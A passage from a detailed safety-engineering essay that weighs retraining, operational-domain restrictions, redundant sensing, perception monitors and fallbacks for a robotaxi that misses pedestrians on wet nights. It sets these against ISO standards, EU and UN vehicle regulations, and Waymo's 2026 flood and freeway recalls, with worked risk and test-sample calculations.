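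A simple monitor without AI can avoid the second argument. Skoglund and colleagues apply this idea to a model that estimates the charge of an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, a fire. A separate monitor measures voltage and temperature and blocks the model's output when they indicate danger. Engineers can then place the strictest safety requirements on the monitor, which is much easier to check than the model.

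This works completely only if the monitor can intervene for every type of failure the model can have. Otherwise, as Skoglund and colleagues point out, the model keeps part of the safety responsibility. Voltage and temperature are good warning signs of overheating, but nothing as simple indicates that a detector has missed a pedestrian. A monitor that flags 80% of the taxi's misses leaves the detector responsible for the rest, so the company still has to show how often the detector misses people.

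Both standards also cover fleet monitoring, which can reveal a weak slice that nobody knew about but can't protect the pedestrian in the encounter that reveals it. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 has a clause on observing systems in service and resolving the safety issues that emerge, and ISO/PAS 8800 has subclauses on collecting field data and evaluating field risk.

### Falling back

According to ISO's 2019 guidance, any handover from the system to a driver must be controllable and must not create additional risk for the driver. Tests should show that drivers can manage it.

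ISO treats foreseeable misuse as a related problem, because a driver who has stopped paying attention cannot take over. In its example, drivers let go of the wheel because they trust a lane-keeping system, which then steers wrongly at the markings before a construction zone. The engineers add a steering-wheel sensor and a warning, and run tests with people in a simulator or similar setting. On a long test drive, the sensor wrongly detects hands on the wheel only when someone has tampered with it.

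These measures do not help a taxi without a driver. ISO's 2022 definitions make the system responsible for the fallback at the taxi's level of automation. A fallback can follow a fault, a detected functional insufficiency or a detected hazardous behaviour, and leaving the ODD is one of ISO's examples. The scope now includes remote operation and remote assistance where they can lead to hazards. The safety analysis would therefore include a remote agent who gives a robotaxi the wrong answer about a school bus.

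The release criteria in the 2019 edition require a fallback whichever option is chosen. Before recommending release, reviewers check whether the function can, when necessary, reach a state without unreasonable risk to the occupants or other road users. They also check whether it warns those people and whether it still works if someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. A function that cannot reach such a state gets neither full nor conditional acceptance. The taxi company would need a safe way to stop even if retraining had solved its problem with wet nights.

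### Whether the road-vehicle standards rank the options

ISO does not rank the options in the 2019 edition. It describes its measures as a collection from which the development team can select a suitable combination. A known hazard can become a safe scenario "by improving the function or by restricting the use/performance of the function", and ISO states no preference for either. Whether the aim is to avoid, reduce or mitigate a risk depends on the risk in question, so these three aims are not a ranking either.

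The 2022 edition keeps the sequence of system modification, functional restrictions, handing over authority and addressing misuse. It adds a subclause on considerations for implementing the measures, and none of its headings mentions an order of priority. ISO/PAS 8800 refers to a general guide for the repeated cycle of assessing and reducing risk but doesn't mention that guide's order of measures.

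That guide does contain a ranking. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, tells the people who draft safety standards which measures should come first:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes a hazard or reduces its risk by changing the product.
2. Guards and protective devices, where safer design cannot reasonably do enough.
3. Information for users, which must not replace the first two.

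Machinery safety uses the same order. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft replacement for the 2010 edition of ISO 12100, covers safer design first, then safeguarding, then information. An earlier version (ISO, 2003) uses this order because protective features built into the machine will probably keep working, whereas even a well-designed safeguard can fail and people may ignore instructions.

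### Arguments for and against importing the ranking

One argument for applying the ranking to cars is that ISO's own rules seem to call for it. Guide 51 covers specifications such as ISO/PAS 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as well as full standards. ISO/IEC recommends that a standard offering several ways to reduce a risk clearly show how to find the most appropriate one, and a list that leaves the choice open does not show this.

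The reasoning behind the ranking also applies to much of the taxi's case. A perception monitor protects a pedestrian only if its alarm comes in time and the fallback then works, whereas a detector that finds the pedestrian does not depend on the alarm or the fallback.

Pipkorn's test-track experiment also supports ranking information low, since some of the drivers crashed even though they were supposed to be supervising the car. A ranking would make it harder for a company to respond to a known weakness by just adding a line to the manual.

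The main objection is that retraining isn't permanent in the way that justifies the top rank. A machine builder who removes a sharp edge can see that it is gone, but a retrained detector still misses some people, may get worse elsewhere and can change again with the next release. For the taxi, one round of retraining left 0.04 collisions per million km, nearly three times the 0.014 left by a restriction that depended on a monitor, so a company that followed the ranking mechanically would choose the riskier option.

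The ranking is also difficult to use here because it applies to the design phase, before a product is in use. The taxi company found its weak slice when its cars were already on the road. It can restrict driving the same evening, but retraining the detector may take months of data collection and testing.

The rank of some options is also unclear. ISO notes that the braking limit in its emergency-braking example can count as either a safety mechanism or a change to the intended behaviour. Retraining the taxi's detector is similarly hard to rank. It changes the design, but the detector is part of the control system, and the new ISO 12100 draft puts the requirements for control systems in its clause on safeguarding.

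The ranking seems more useful as a requirement to justify a choice than as a fixed order. Guide 51 allows safeguards where safer design cannot "reasonably" remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough. The taxi company could justify a restriction by showing that retraining had not been enough, and it would have to reconsider the restriction when a better detector became available.

### Safer design or operating rule

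An ODD restriction is the hardest option to classify, but several definitions suggest it is a form of safer design. ISO/IEC includes changes to a product's "operating characteristics" in inherently safe design. Under the same heading, the ISO 12100 draft lists ways to limit people's exposure to hazards, such as moving maintenance points out of the danger zone. Keeping the taxi away from pedestrians it cannot detect also limits exposure. For road vehicles, ISO defines a functional modification as a change to the functional specification, and the ODD consists of specified conditions, so restricting it may count as a functional modification.

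Other parts of the same documents suggest that restricting the operational design domain is not inherently safe design. In the machinery draft, ISO counts a measure as inherently safe design only if it works without guards or protective devices, but a taxi that avoids wet nights needs a sensor or forecast to recognise them. Guide 51 also lists the organisation of work and supervision as separate kinds of measure, which would cover a dispatcher who calls the taxis back when rain is coming.

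Machine builders have a counterpart to the ODD, the "limits of the machinery", which cover its use, space and time. They set these limits before they look for hazards, just as a company normally writes an ODD, but the taxi company would be changing its ODD in response to a hazard it had already found.

The answer therefore depends on how the company enforces the restriction.

| Restriction | Closest category | Reason |
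|---|---|---|
| The software never accepts trips after sunset | Safer design | It works without detecting the hazardous condition |
| A sensor detects water on the road and the taxi leaves it | Safeguard | It fails if the sensor fails |
| A dispatcher cancels trips when the forecast is for rain | Organisation of work | It depends on people and forecasts |
| The manual warns against wet roads at night | Information | It depends on someone following it |

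By this reading, a ban on all night driving would rank above a ban on driving only on wet nights. The broader ban is more reliable, but the company would have to decide whether giving up so much more service for that reliability was reasonable.

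## What regulators require

A company with a good argument can depart from a voluntary standard, but binding rules leave it less room to do so. American federal law mainly applies once a vehicle with a safety defect is on the road, while European law mainly applies before a vehicle is allowed there.

### The American duty to remedy a defect

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the taxi company needs no federal approval before it installs a retrained detector. Its duties begin when it learns of a safety defect. Under federal law, a defect can be in a vehicle's performance as well as its parts, and it is a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. The taxi's misses on wet nights could therefore be a defect even though no part is broken. The law sets no collision rate at which a risk becomes unreasonable, so meeting the company's own target of 0.02 would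 not prove that the risk is reasonable.

A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days. It must then remedy the defect free of charge by repairing the vehicle, replacing it or refunding the price. Waymo's safety board decided on the flood recall on Friday 24 April 2026, and the company reported it on 1 May, the last day allowed.

Waymo restricted where its cars drove before the flood recall and before the first freeway recall, but NHTSA recorded neither restriction as the final remedy. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the flood recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the remedy as "currently under development" and the narrower scope of operation as an "interim remedy". The freeway letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), also describes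 the restriction as interim and reports that Waymo will update the software to detect and avoid construction zones.

Only the flood letter contains the heading "Remedy Not Supplied". Under it, NHTSA demands that Waymo describe the remedy in an amended report, but does not reject the restriction as a remedy. In its flood report, published by NHTSA, Waymo had left the remedy type blank and written only that it was developing the final remedy.

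The remedy did not exist yet in the freeway case either, but Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June, named software as the remedy type and outlined what the update would do. NHTSA's letter of the same day does not have that heading. The heading therefore seems to mark a missing description, and a company can still owe a remedy when the heading is absent. Waymo filed an amended report on 2 July, after the new software had reached all its driverless cars.

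### Whether a permanent restriction could be the remedy

The letters do not show whether a permanent restriction would count as a repair, because Waymo presented both restrictions as temporary. The law does not require a repair to preserve every function, so a permanent restriction may be allowed. There is also a precedent in Tesla's 2022 recall of cars that could play sounds through an outside speaker while moving, which could drown out the warning sound for pedestrians. Tesla's remedy was an update that disabled the feature whenever the car was in drive, neutral or reverse. Keeping a taxi off wet roads at night would also limit when a function works, though much more service would be lost.

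Waymo's descriptions of the recalled equipment support the same reading. In the flood report, it defined the equipment as its driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", which excludes the system after its scope was narrowed. In the freeway report, it excluded vehicles that could not drive on freeways without a driver. If those vehicles do not have the defect, permanently removing that ability from the other vehicles should cure the defect in them too.

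One objection is that a private buyer would lose part of what they paid for. This matters less for a robotaxi company like Waymo that owns its whole fleet.

A restriction must work to be an adequate remedy. A month after Waymo introduced its flood restriction, one of its cars drove into a flooded road in Atlanta before any official alert, so making the restriction permanent would not have made it adequate. NHTSA can also examine a remedy later, as it is doing with the school-bus update.

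A permanent restriction could probably count as the remedy if the taxi reliably keeps to it. The company's evidence for this would include tests of how often its forecasts and sensors detect wet nights.

Neither NHTSA letter ordered Waymo to stop driving anywhere, but a state can impose such a restriction. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because it considered the cars an imminent hazard, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It has since filed another recall, whose remedy is still in development.

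### European approval of fully automated vehicles

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for driverless vehicles. It covers passenger services in a predefined area, so it would apply to the taxi.

The regulation remains in force, as amended by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Driverless vehicles have so far entered the market under a scheme limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The European Commission has begun to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking, but it still applies to robotaxi companies that rely on the scheme.

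The Commission includes missed detections and disturbances such as rain under operational safety. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but the Commission suggests in a footnote an overall figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation.

If the taxi averages 40 km/h, it takes 25,000 hours to drive a million km, so the suggested figure works out to at most 0.0025 deaths from all causes combined over that distance. If one in eight of the 0.02 collisions in the company's target were fatal, wet nights alone would reach that limit.

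The regulation affects each option differently.

| Option | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Improve the model | Software updates must follow UN Regulation 156 |
| Restrict the ODD | The car must recognise its limits, anticipate leaving them and stop safely when it reaches them |
| Add redundant sensing | No specific sensor is compulsory, but the safety concept must cover falling back to partial operation or a back-up system |
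| Add a perception monitor | The car must evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task |
| Fall back | The car must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |

A car must recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, time of day and light intensity. The list does not include the state of the road surface, but it is not exhaustive, and the manufacturer sets its own operational design domain. If the taxi company excluded wet roads at night, its cars would have to recognise those conditions.

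If the company kept wet nights in the ODD, the taxi would have to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h when driving at speeds up to 60 km/h. The Commission names no acceptable miss rate. The taxi's weakness could easily go unnoticed in a few test runs, since a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians has a 60% chance of detecting the pedestrian in every one of ten independent runs. The authority would therefore have to rely heavily on the company's own evidence.

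A better detector may not be enough to meet another requirement. A car at 50 km/h must avoid someone who enters its lane about 20 metres (1.41 seconds) ahead, whatever the environmental conditions. The calculation assumes braking at 6 m/s², but on the slippery wet road that Vassilev and colleagues assumed, the car would need about 44 metres to stop. The company could use other parameters only if it documented its assumptions and showed that they leave no unreasonable risk.

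The rules on stopping could also leave a taxi stranded overnight on a wet road. The taxi may not leave its minimal risk condition until its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. An operator may ask the taxi to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, but the automated system must do the driving. The company therefore could not use remote driving as its fallback.

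The 2026 amendment is more lenient about false alarms, but only for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. If a positioning error, for example, makes a parking car appear to have left its ODD, the car may continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside.

### Approval of changes to the software

Under UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer must check whether an update affects the approved characteristics of the vehicle. If it does, the manufacturer must get the approval extended before releasing the update. ISO/PAS 8800 and a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rule-making, both treat a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation, so cars cannot keep learning on the road without it.

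Changing the declared ODD probably involves the authority too, because the manufacturer has to describe the ODD and any environmental restrictions when it applies for approval. But an approval does not oblige a company to drive, so the taxi company could keep its cars in the depot on the next wet night while it prepared the paperwork. If a retrained detector needed a new approval, the company could not use it until the approval was granted.

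### The UN rules for automated driving

For cars that still have a driver to fall back on, the Commission refers to UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which is already in force. It covers roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so it would not apply to the taxi's city streets.

When such a car asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least 10 seconds before beginning a minimal risk manoeuvre, though it can start sooner after a severe failure. This minimum is slightly longer than the 8.65 seconds that follow from the studies Liang and colleagues reviewed.

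Regulation 157 also requires the manufacturer to have a strategy for detecting weather that shortens the car's sensing range and compensating for it. Examples include preventing activation, handing control back to the driver and slowing down, in no order of preference. These are forms of ODD restriction and fallback, and a manufacturer can use them without first trying to improve the model.

The newer rules cover driving without a human fallback. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

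The UN has two parallel regulations. UN Regulation 185 sets conditions for approval in countries that belong to a 1958 agreement. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members write the rules into their own law. The United States belongs only to the 1998 agreement, so adoption at the UN does not by itself bind Waymo there.

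GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed global technical regulation. Manufacturers would need a safety management system, a safety case and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and would have to monitor their vehicles after release. According to the law firm Sidley, a draft requires manufacturers to investigate and report safety-relevant events and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards. Under such a rule, the taxi company would still have to investigate safety-relevant events on wet nights after its original safety case had passed.

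The drafters left manufacturers considerable freedom in how a system responds to failures. A June 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) calls for manufacturers to describe this response, and lists fallback, redundancy, diverse systems and removal of functions as possibilities. According to another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the UN rules set out when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", their counterpart to the minimal risk condition, but not how. The car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on.

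These details may change soon, since GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### The order of measures in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act ranks the measures that the provider of a high-risk AI system must take. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give the system's users information and, where appropriate, training. For the taxi, this order would favour a better detector over a perception monitor, unless the company could show that further improvement was not technically feasible.

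However, Article 9 does not apply directly to cars. Under the Act, vehicles remain subject to their own approval rules, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The ranking could therefore apply to driverless taxis through a future vehicle regulation. The recitals of the March 2026 amendment do not mention the AI Act.

The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date when its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products would start to apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Article 9 would not apply directly to the taxi under either date.

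### Aviation and the domain of the learned component

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD), which describes those for the learned component. Engineers define the ODD through parameters of the component's inputs, including their ranges and distributions. For a camera that helps a pilot find the runway, the parameters could include image brightness as well as weather.

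EASA expects the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within these limits and to alert users if any do not. This requirement is more detailed than the EU's list of road conditions. But if the company's data included many wet nights, this monitoring, like other checks for unfamiliar input, would not raise an alarm on them unless the company had removed that weak slice from the component's operational design domain.

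The guidance is not binding, although EASA began consulting on formal specifications in November 2025. It covers only systems that assist people or work alongside them, so a pilot can respond to the alert, whereas in the taxi the automated system would have to respond itself.

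## Combining the options and deciding their order

Neither the standards nor the regulators settle which option the taxi company should use first. The order depends on how soon each option can start as well as on how well it works. The company can decide in six steps:

1. Limit exposure at once if the risk is above the target. The danger continues while engineers investigate, and they can restrict driving before they know the cause.
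2. Find the cause, because it determines which other options can work.
3. Strike out the options whose premises fail. A low estimate of risk is worthless if it relies on details that the camera never recorded.
4. Calculate the residual risk and the lost service for each remaining option.
5. Choose a combination and test it as a whole, since one measure can change how well another works.
6. Before testing begins, fix the evidence that would justify lifting the restriction. After months of lost income, a company may be tempted to accept a weak result.

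The company should also restrict driving immediately if the total risk meets the target but one group of road users bears too much of it.

### From the first evening to a shortlist

A fleet that drives 20,000 km a day covers 3.6 million km in six months. If the company kept driving on wet nights while it worked on a remedy, it would expect 0.36 collisions in the slice over that time, compared with 0.05 if it stayed off wet roads at night.

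The lower figure depends on the taxis recognising the condition in time in 90% of encounters, which the company has not yet shown on the first evening. It could therefore stop all night driving at first and lose about 6,000 km of service a day. Once wet-road recognition has passed its test, the company can resume driving on dry nights, which reduces the loss to about 1,400 km a day, including false alarms. The first restriction should be broad enough to work without any unproven sensor, and the company can narrow it as it learns more.

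To find the cause, Burton recommends working forward from each known shortcoming of the model to the harm it could lead to, and backward from each observed failure. Burton then divides measures into design-time measures, such as better training data, which remove causes, and operation-time measures, such as a monitor or a comparison with another sensor, which keep the remaining errors from leading to harm.

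The taxi's camera recorded most of the people its detector missed, so retraining remains an option. The company can rule out a second identical camera, which would record the same reflections, and a takeover request, because nobody in the car can drive. If a weakness depended only on pedestrians' clothing, the company would also rule out the restriction. Burton warns that some errors, such as missed objects, may have no effective countermeasure during operation, which means relying more on the design of the model.

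### The options side by side

The deployment times below are rough assumptions. The other figures come from the calculations for each option and apply to every million km.

| Option | Collisions | Service cost | Time to deploy | Premise most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.1 | None | None | The risk is acceptable |
| Retrain once, to a 2% miss rate | 0.04 | None | 3–6 months | The images contain enough information |
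| Stay off wet roads at night | 0.014 | 70,000 km | Days for a forecast rule, longer for a tested sensor | The taxi recognises the condition in time |
| Stay off all roads at night | 0 | 300,000 km | Same evening | The business can do without night trips |
| Add a second sensor | 0.01–0.04 | About 500 extra brakings | A year or more | The two sensors miss different people |
| Add a monitor with a fallback | 0.028 | About 10 slowdowns or stops, more with false alarms on empty roads | 6 months or more | The monitor flags most misses in time |

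The restrictions are the only measures that can meet the target within days. The second sensor is the only single measure in the table that might meet the target and keep the taxis running on wet nights. But if it misses too much of what the camera misses, it leaves as much risk as one round of retraining. Retraining and the monitor each fall short of the target, but neither requires cancelling trips, so the company has good reason to try them together.

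### Why the effects do not multiply

Retraining leaves 4 misses per million km. If the monitor still flags 80% of them and the fallback handles 90% of those alarms safely, the remaining misses are

4 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 1.12,

or about 0.011 collisions, little more than half the target.

But the company measured the 80% on the original detector, and retraining may mainly remove the misses that were easy to flag. Suppose many of the original misses were flickers, in which the detector found a pedestrian, lost them for half a second and found them again. A monitor that compares successive frames can catch these, and extra training images may well fix them too. People the detector never finds are harder for both the monitor and retraining to address. Burton similarly distinguishes sporadic errors, which later processing can often filter out, from errors over many consecutive frames, which are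 harder to detect.

The monitor originally flagged 8 of the 10 misses. If the six misses that retraining removed were all among those 8, the monitor would flag only 2 of the remaining 4. Combining retraining with the monitor and fallback would then leave 2.2 misses, or 0.022 collisions, which is above the target. The share of misses flagged could also fall below 50%, because retraining changes the detector's internal values and a monitor trained on the old ones may no longer detect errors. If the monitor flags only 40%, 2.56 misses remain, or about 0.026 collisions, which is only slightly better than the 0.028 that the monitor and fallback achieved with the old detector. To meet the target, the monitor has to flag at least 56% of the retrained detector's misses.

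A second sensor can lose its whole benefit in this way. Suppose retraining leaves the detector missing 4 of the 10 people it originally missed, and the second sensor also misses 4 of those 10. Multiplying the two effects gives 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6 remaining misses. But the sensor adds nothing if it misses the same 4 people as the retrained detector, and no misses remain if it detects all 4 of them.

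In general, if one measure alone leaves a share a of the original misses and another alone leaves a share b, the two together leave a share between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

The product a × b lies between these limits and is correct only if the two measures succeed independently. Even the upper limit assumes that neither measure makes the other worse, but retraining can make a learned monitor worse.

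One measure can also make another more effective. Driving at 30 km/h on wet nights gives the detector more time to find a person and shortens the stopping distance, so some alarms that would have been too late come early enough. Multiplying separately measured effects could then understate their combined benefit. Burton cites slower driving in certain weather as a measure outside the learned system that allows engineers to accept weaker performance from that system.

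Burton handles these interactions by setting two requirements for each class of error, one for the model and one for the share of remaining errors that the operation-time measures must catch. The two depend on each other, so changing the detector also changes the requirement for the monitor. The company therefore has to run the retrained detector and the monitor together on the same wet-night encounters and count the misses that the monitor fails to catch.

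### The evidence needed to lift the restriction

The target allows the taxi to miss and fail to react safely to 1% of pedestrians on wet roads at night. A test of the whole combination counts an encounter as a failure only if the detector misses the pedestrian and the monitor and fallback do not bring about a safe reaction. Passing would take 299 encounters without a failure, the same number as for the detector alone.

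While the restriction is in force, the cars have only 20 of these encounters per million km, so collecting 299 would take about 15 million km. The company can instead have people drive the cars on wet nights while the detector and monitor run in the background. These drives show whether an alarm would have come in time, but the company has to test the fallback's braking on a track.

It is also harder to prove that a combination meets the target when its margin is small. If the true failure rate is 1.12 in 200 encounters, the taxi has only about a 19% chance of completing 299 encounters without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, the company would need to test about 2,550 encounters and allow up to 17 failures. That would take nearly 13 million km of ordinary driving, or 255 hours on a track at ten runs an hour. An extra measure that widens the margin, such as a lower speed on wet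 nights, could reduce testing enough to justify the slower trips.

The company also has to limit the number of attempts. A version with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tested 14 such versions on separate sets of encounters, the chance of at least one passing would be about 50%.

Finally, the plan needs a condition for bringing the restriction back. If the company reopens wet nights and reviews its recordings for failures, five failures in the first million km would be a sensible limit. There is less than a 1% chance of reaching it if the combination works as calculated. If the taxi still fails 10 times per million km, the chance is about 97%, and the company would probably reach the limit before anyone was hit.

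If no combination passes, the restriction stays. Burton expects that many applications will need a narrower range of scenarios or lower availability before a convincing safety argument is possible. The retrained detector is still worth installing if it is no worse elsewhere, because it protects people in the 20 encounters where the taxi fails to recognise the wet road. At a miss rate of 2%, those encounters and the exits together cause 0.008 collisions instead of 0.014.

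### The two freeway recalls of 2026

In 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars repeatedly entered lanes closed for construction, then reopened it. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo reports that a safety committee then restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

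On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Either Waymo had lifted the April restriction by then, or the restriction did not cover those roads. After a meeting the next day, the committee restricted freeway driving again.

Waymo said the cars entered construction zones because they failed to recognise them, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It is unclear how often each occurred. On 8 June, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,871 driving systems (recall 26E035).

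Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when the software detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and to let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

Waymo began to reopen freeways on 25 June, four days before the last driverless car received the update. Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that public rides returned about a month later. Gizmodo quotes Waymo as saying the reopening covered its entire service area, "including areas with construction".

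Waymo cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers, citing documents from the later recall, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also described three cars entering a closure on US Route 101, which Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) dates to 5 November. These may be the same three cars that Rivers dates to 9 November. On 6 November, another Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 while workers removed crash debris.

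The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a second recall over closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November the only remedy was to keep them off freeways, Rivers reports. None of the reported entries into closed lanes, in spring or autumn, caused a collision or an injury.

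### What would have justified reopening the freeways

The three restrictions had different conditions for ending.

| Restriction | Condition for lifting it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, April | Operational measures in place | Seven entries on 18 May |
| Waymo, May | Root causes identified and "appropriately addressed" | Reopening from 25 June, new entries from 1 October |
| California, 11 November | Waymo shows that its corrective actions are effective | No final remedy by 30 November |

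Only California's condition explicitly requires proof that the remedy works. Waymo's amended recall report of 2 July describes the new software and gives the installation dates, but includes no test results. The form has no heading for them, so Waymo may have had unpublished results. It may also have used the month before public rides resumed as a trial. The public evidence for reopening was that Waymo had named the causes and installed a remedy.

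The autumn entries that Rivers reports began two months after public rides returned. Even if there were none before October, two months without an entry would have been weak evidence, because the cars may have met few closures. Waymo would have needed to count the closures its cars met, as well as the days or miles they drove. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 100 of the closures it meets, Waymo would need 299 closures without an entry, and 2,995 to show fewer than 1 in 1,000.

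These would have to be different closures, because several cars can make the same mistake at the same cones. The 13 spring entries happened on only three dates, so they probably represent far fewer than 13 independent failures.

The tests would also have to cover both causes. An empty closed lane on a quiet freeway tests recognition. A car that recognises every cone could still prioritise wrongly, so engineers have to add another hazard, such as a vehicle cutting in, that is easiest to avoid by entering the closed lane.

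Several parts of the June remedy, including giving construction zones more weight and slowing down in them, depended on the car first detecting a possible zone. Slowing down on suspicion alone helps when the car is uncertain, but not when it detects no sign of a zone. The update also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only where the car detected a possible construction zone. That improvement may not have applied on Highway 280, where police were holding back traffic for a debris clearance. Advance information about closures does not depend on the car's perception, but it covers only closures that Waymo knows about.

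It is hard to tell how much the June remedy helped. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet grew between the two periods, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so the rate per closure may have fallen even though the counts are similar.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and has cited an 82% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. That figure is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles, so its cars could still perform poorly in closed freeway lanes.

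To resume driverless service on California's freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Requiring both detection and response covers both causes of the spring entries. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect evidence while the driverless service is suspended. The reported conditions don't specify a number of closures or an acceptable rate of entries. Unless Waymo and the DMV agree on those figures before the results are in, they could disagree about whether the evidence is enough.
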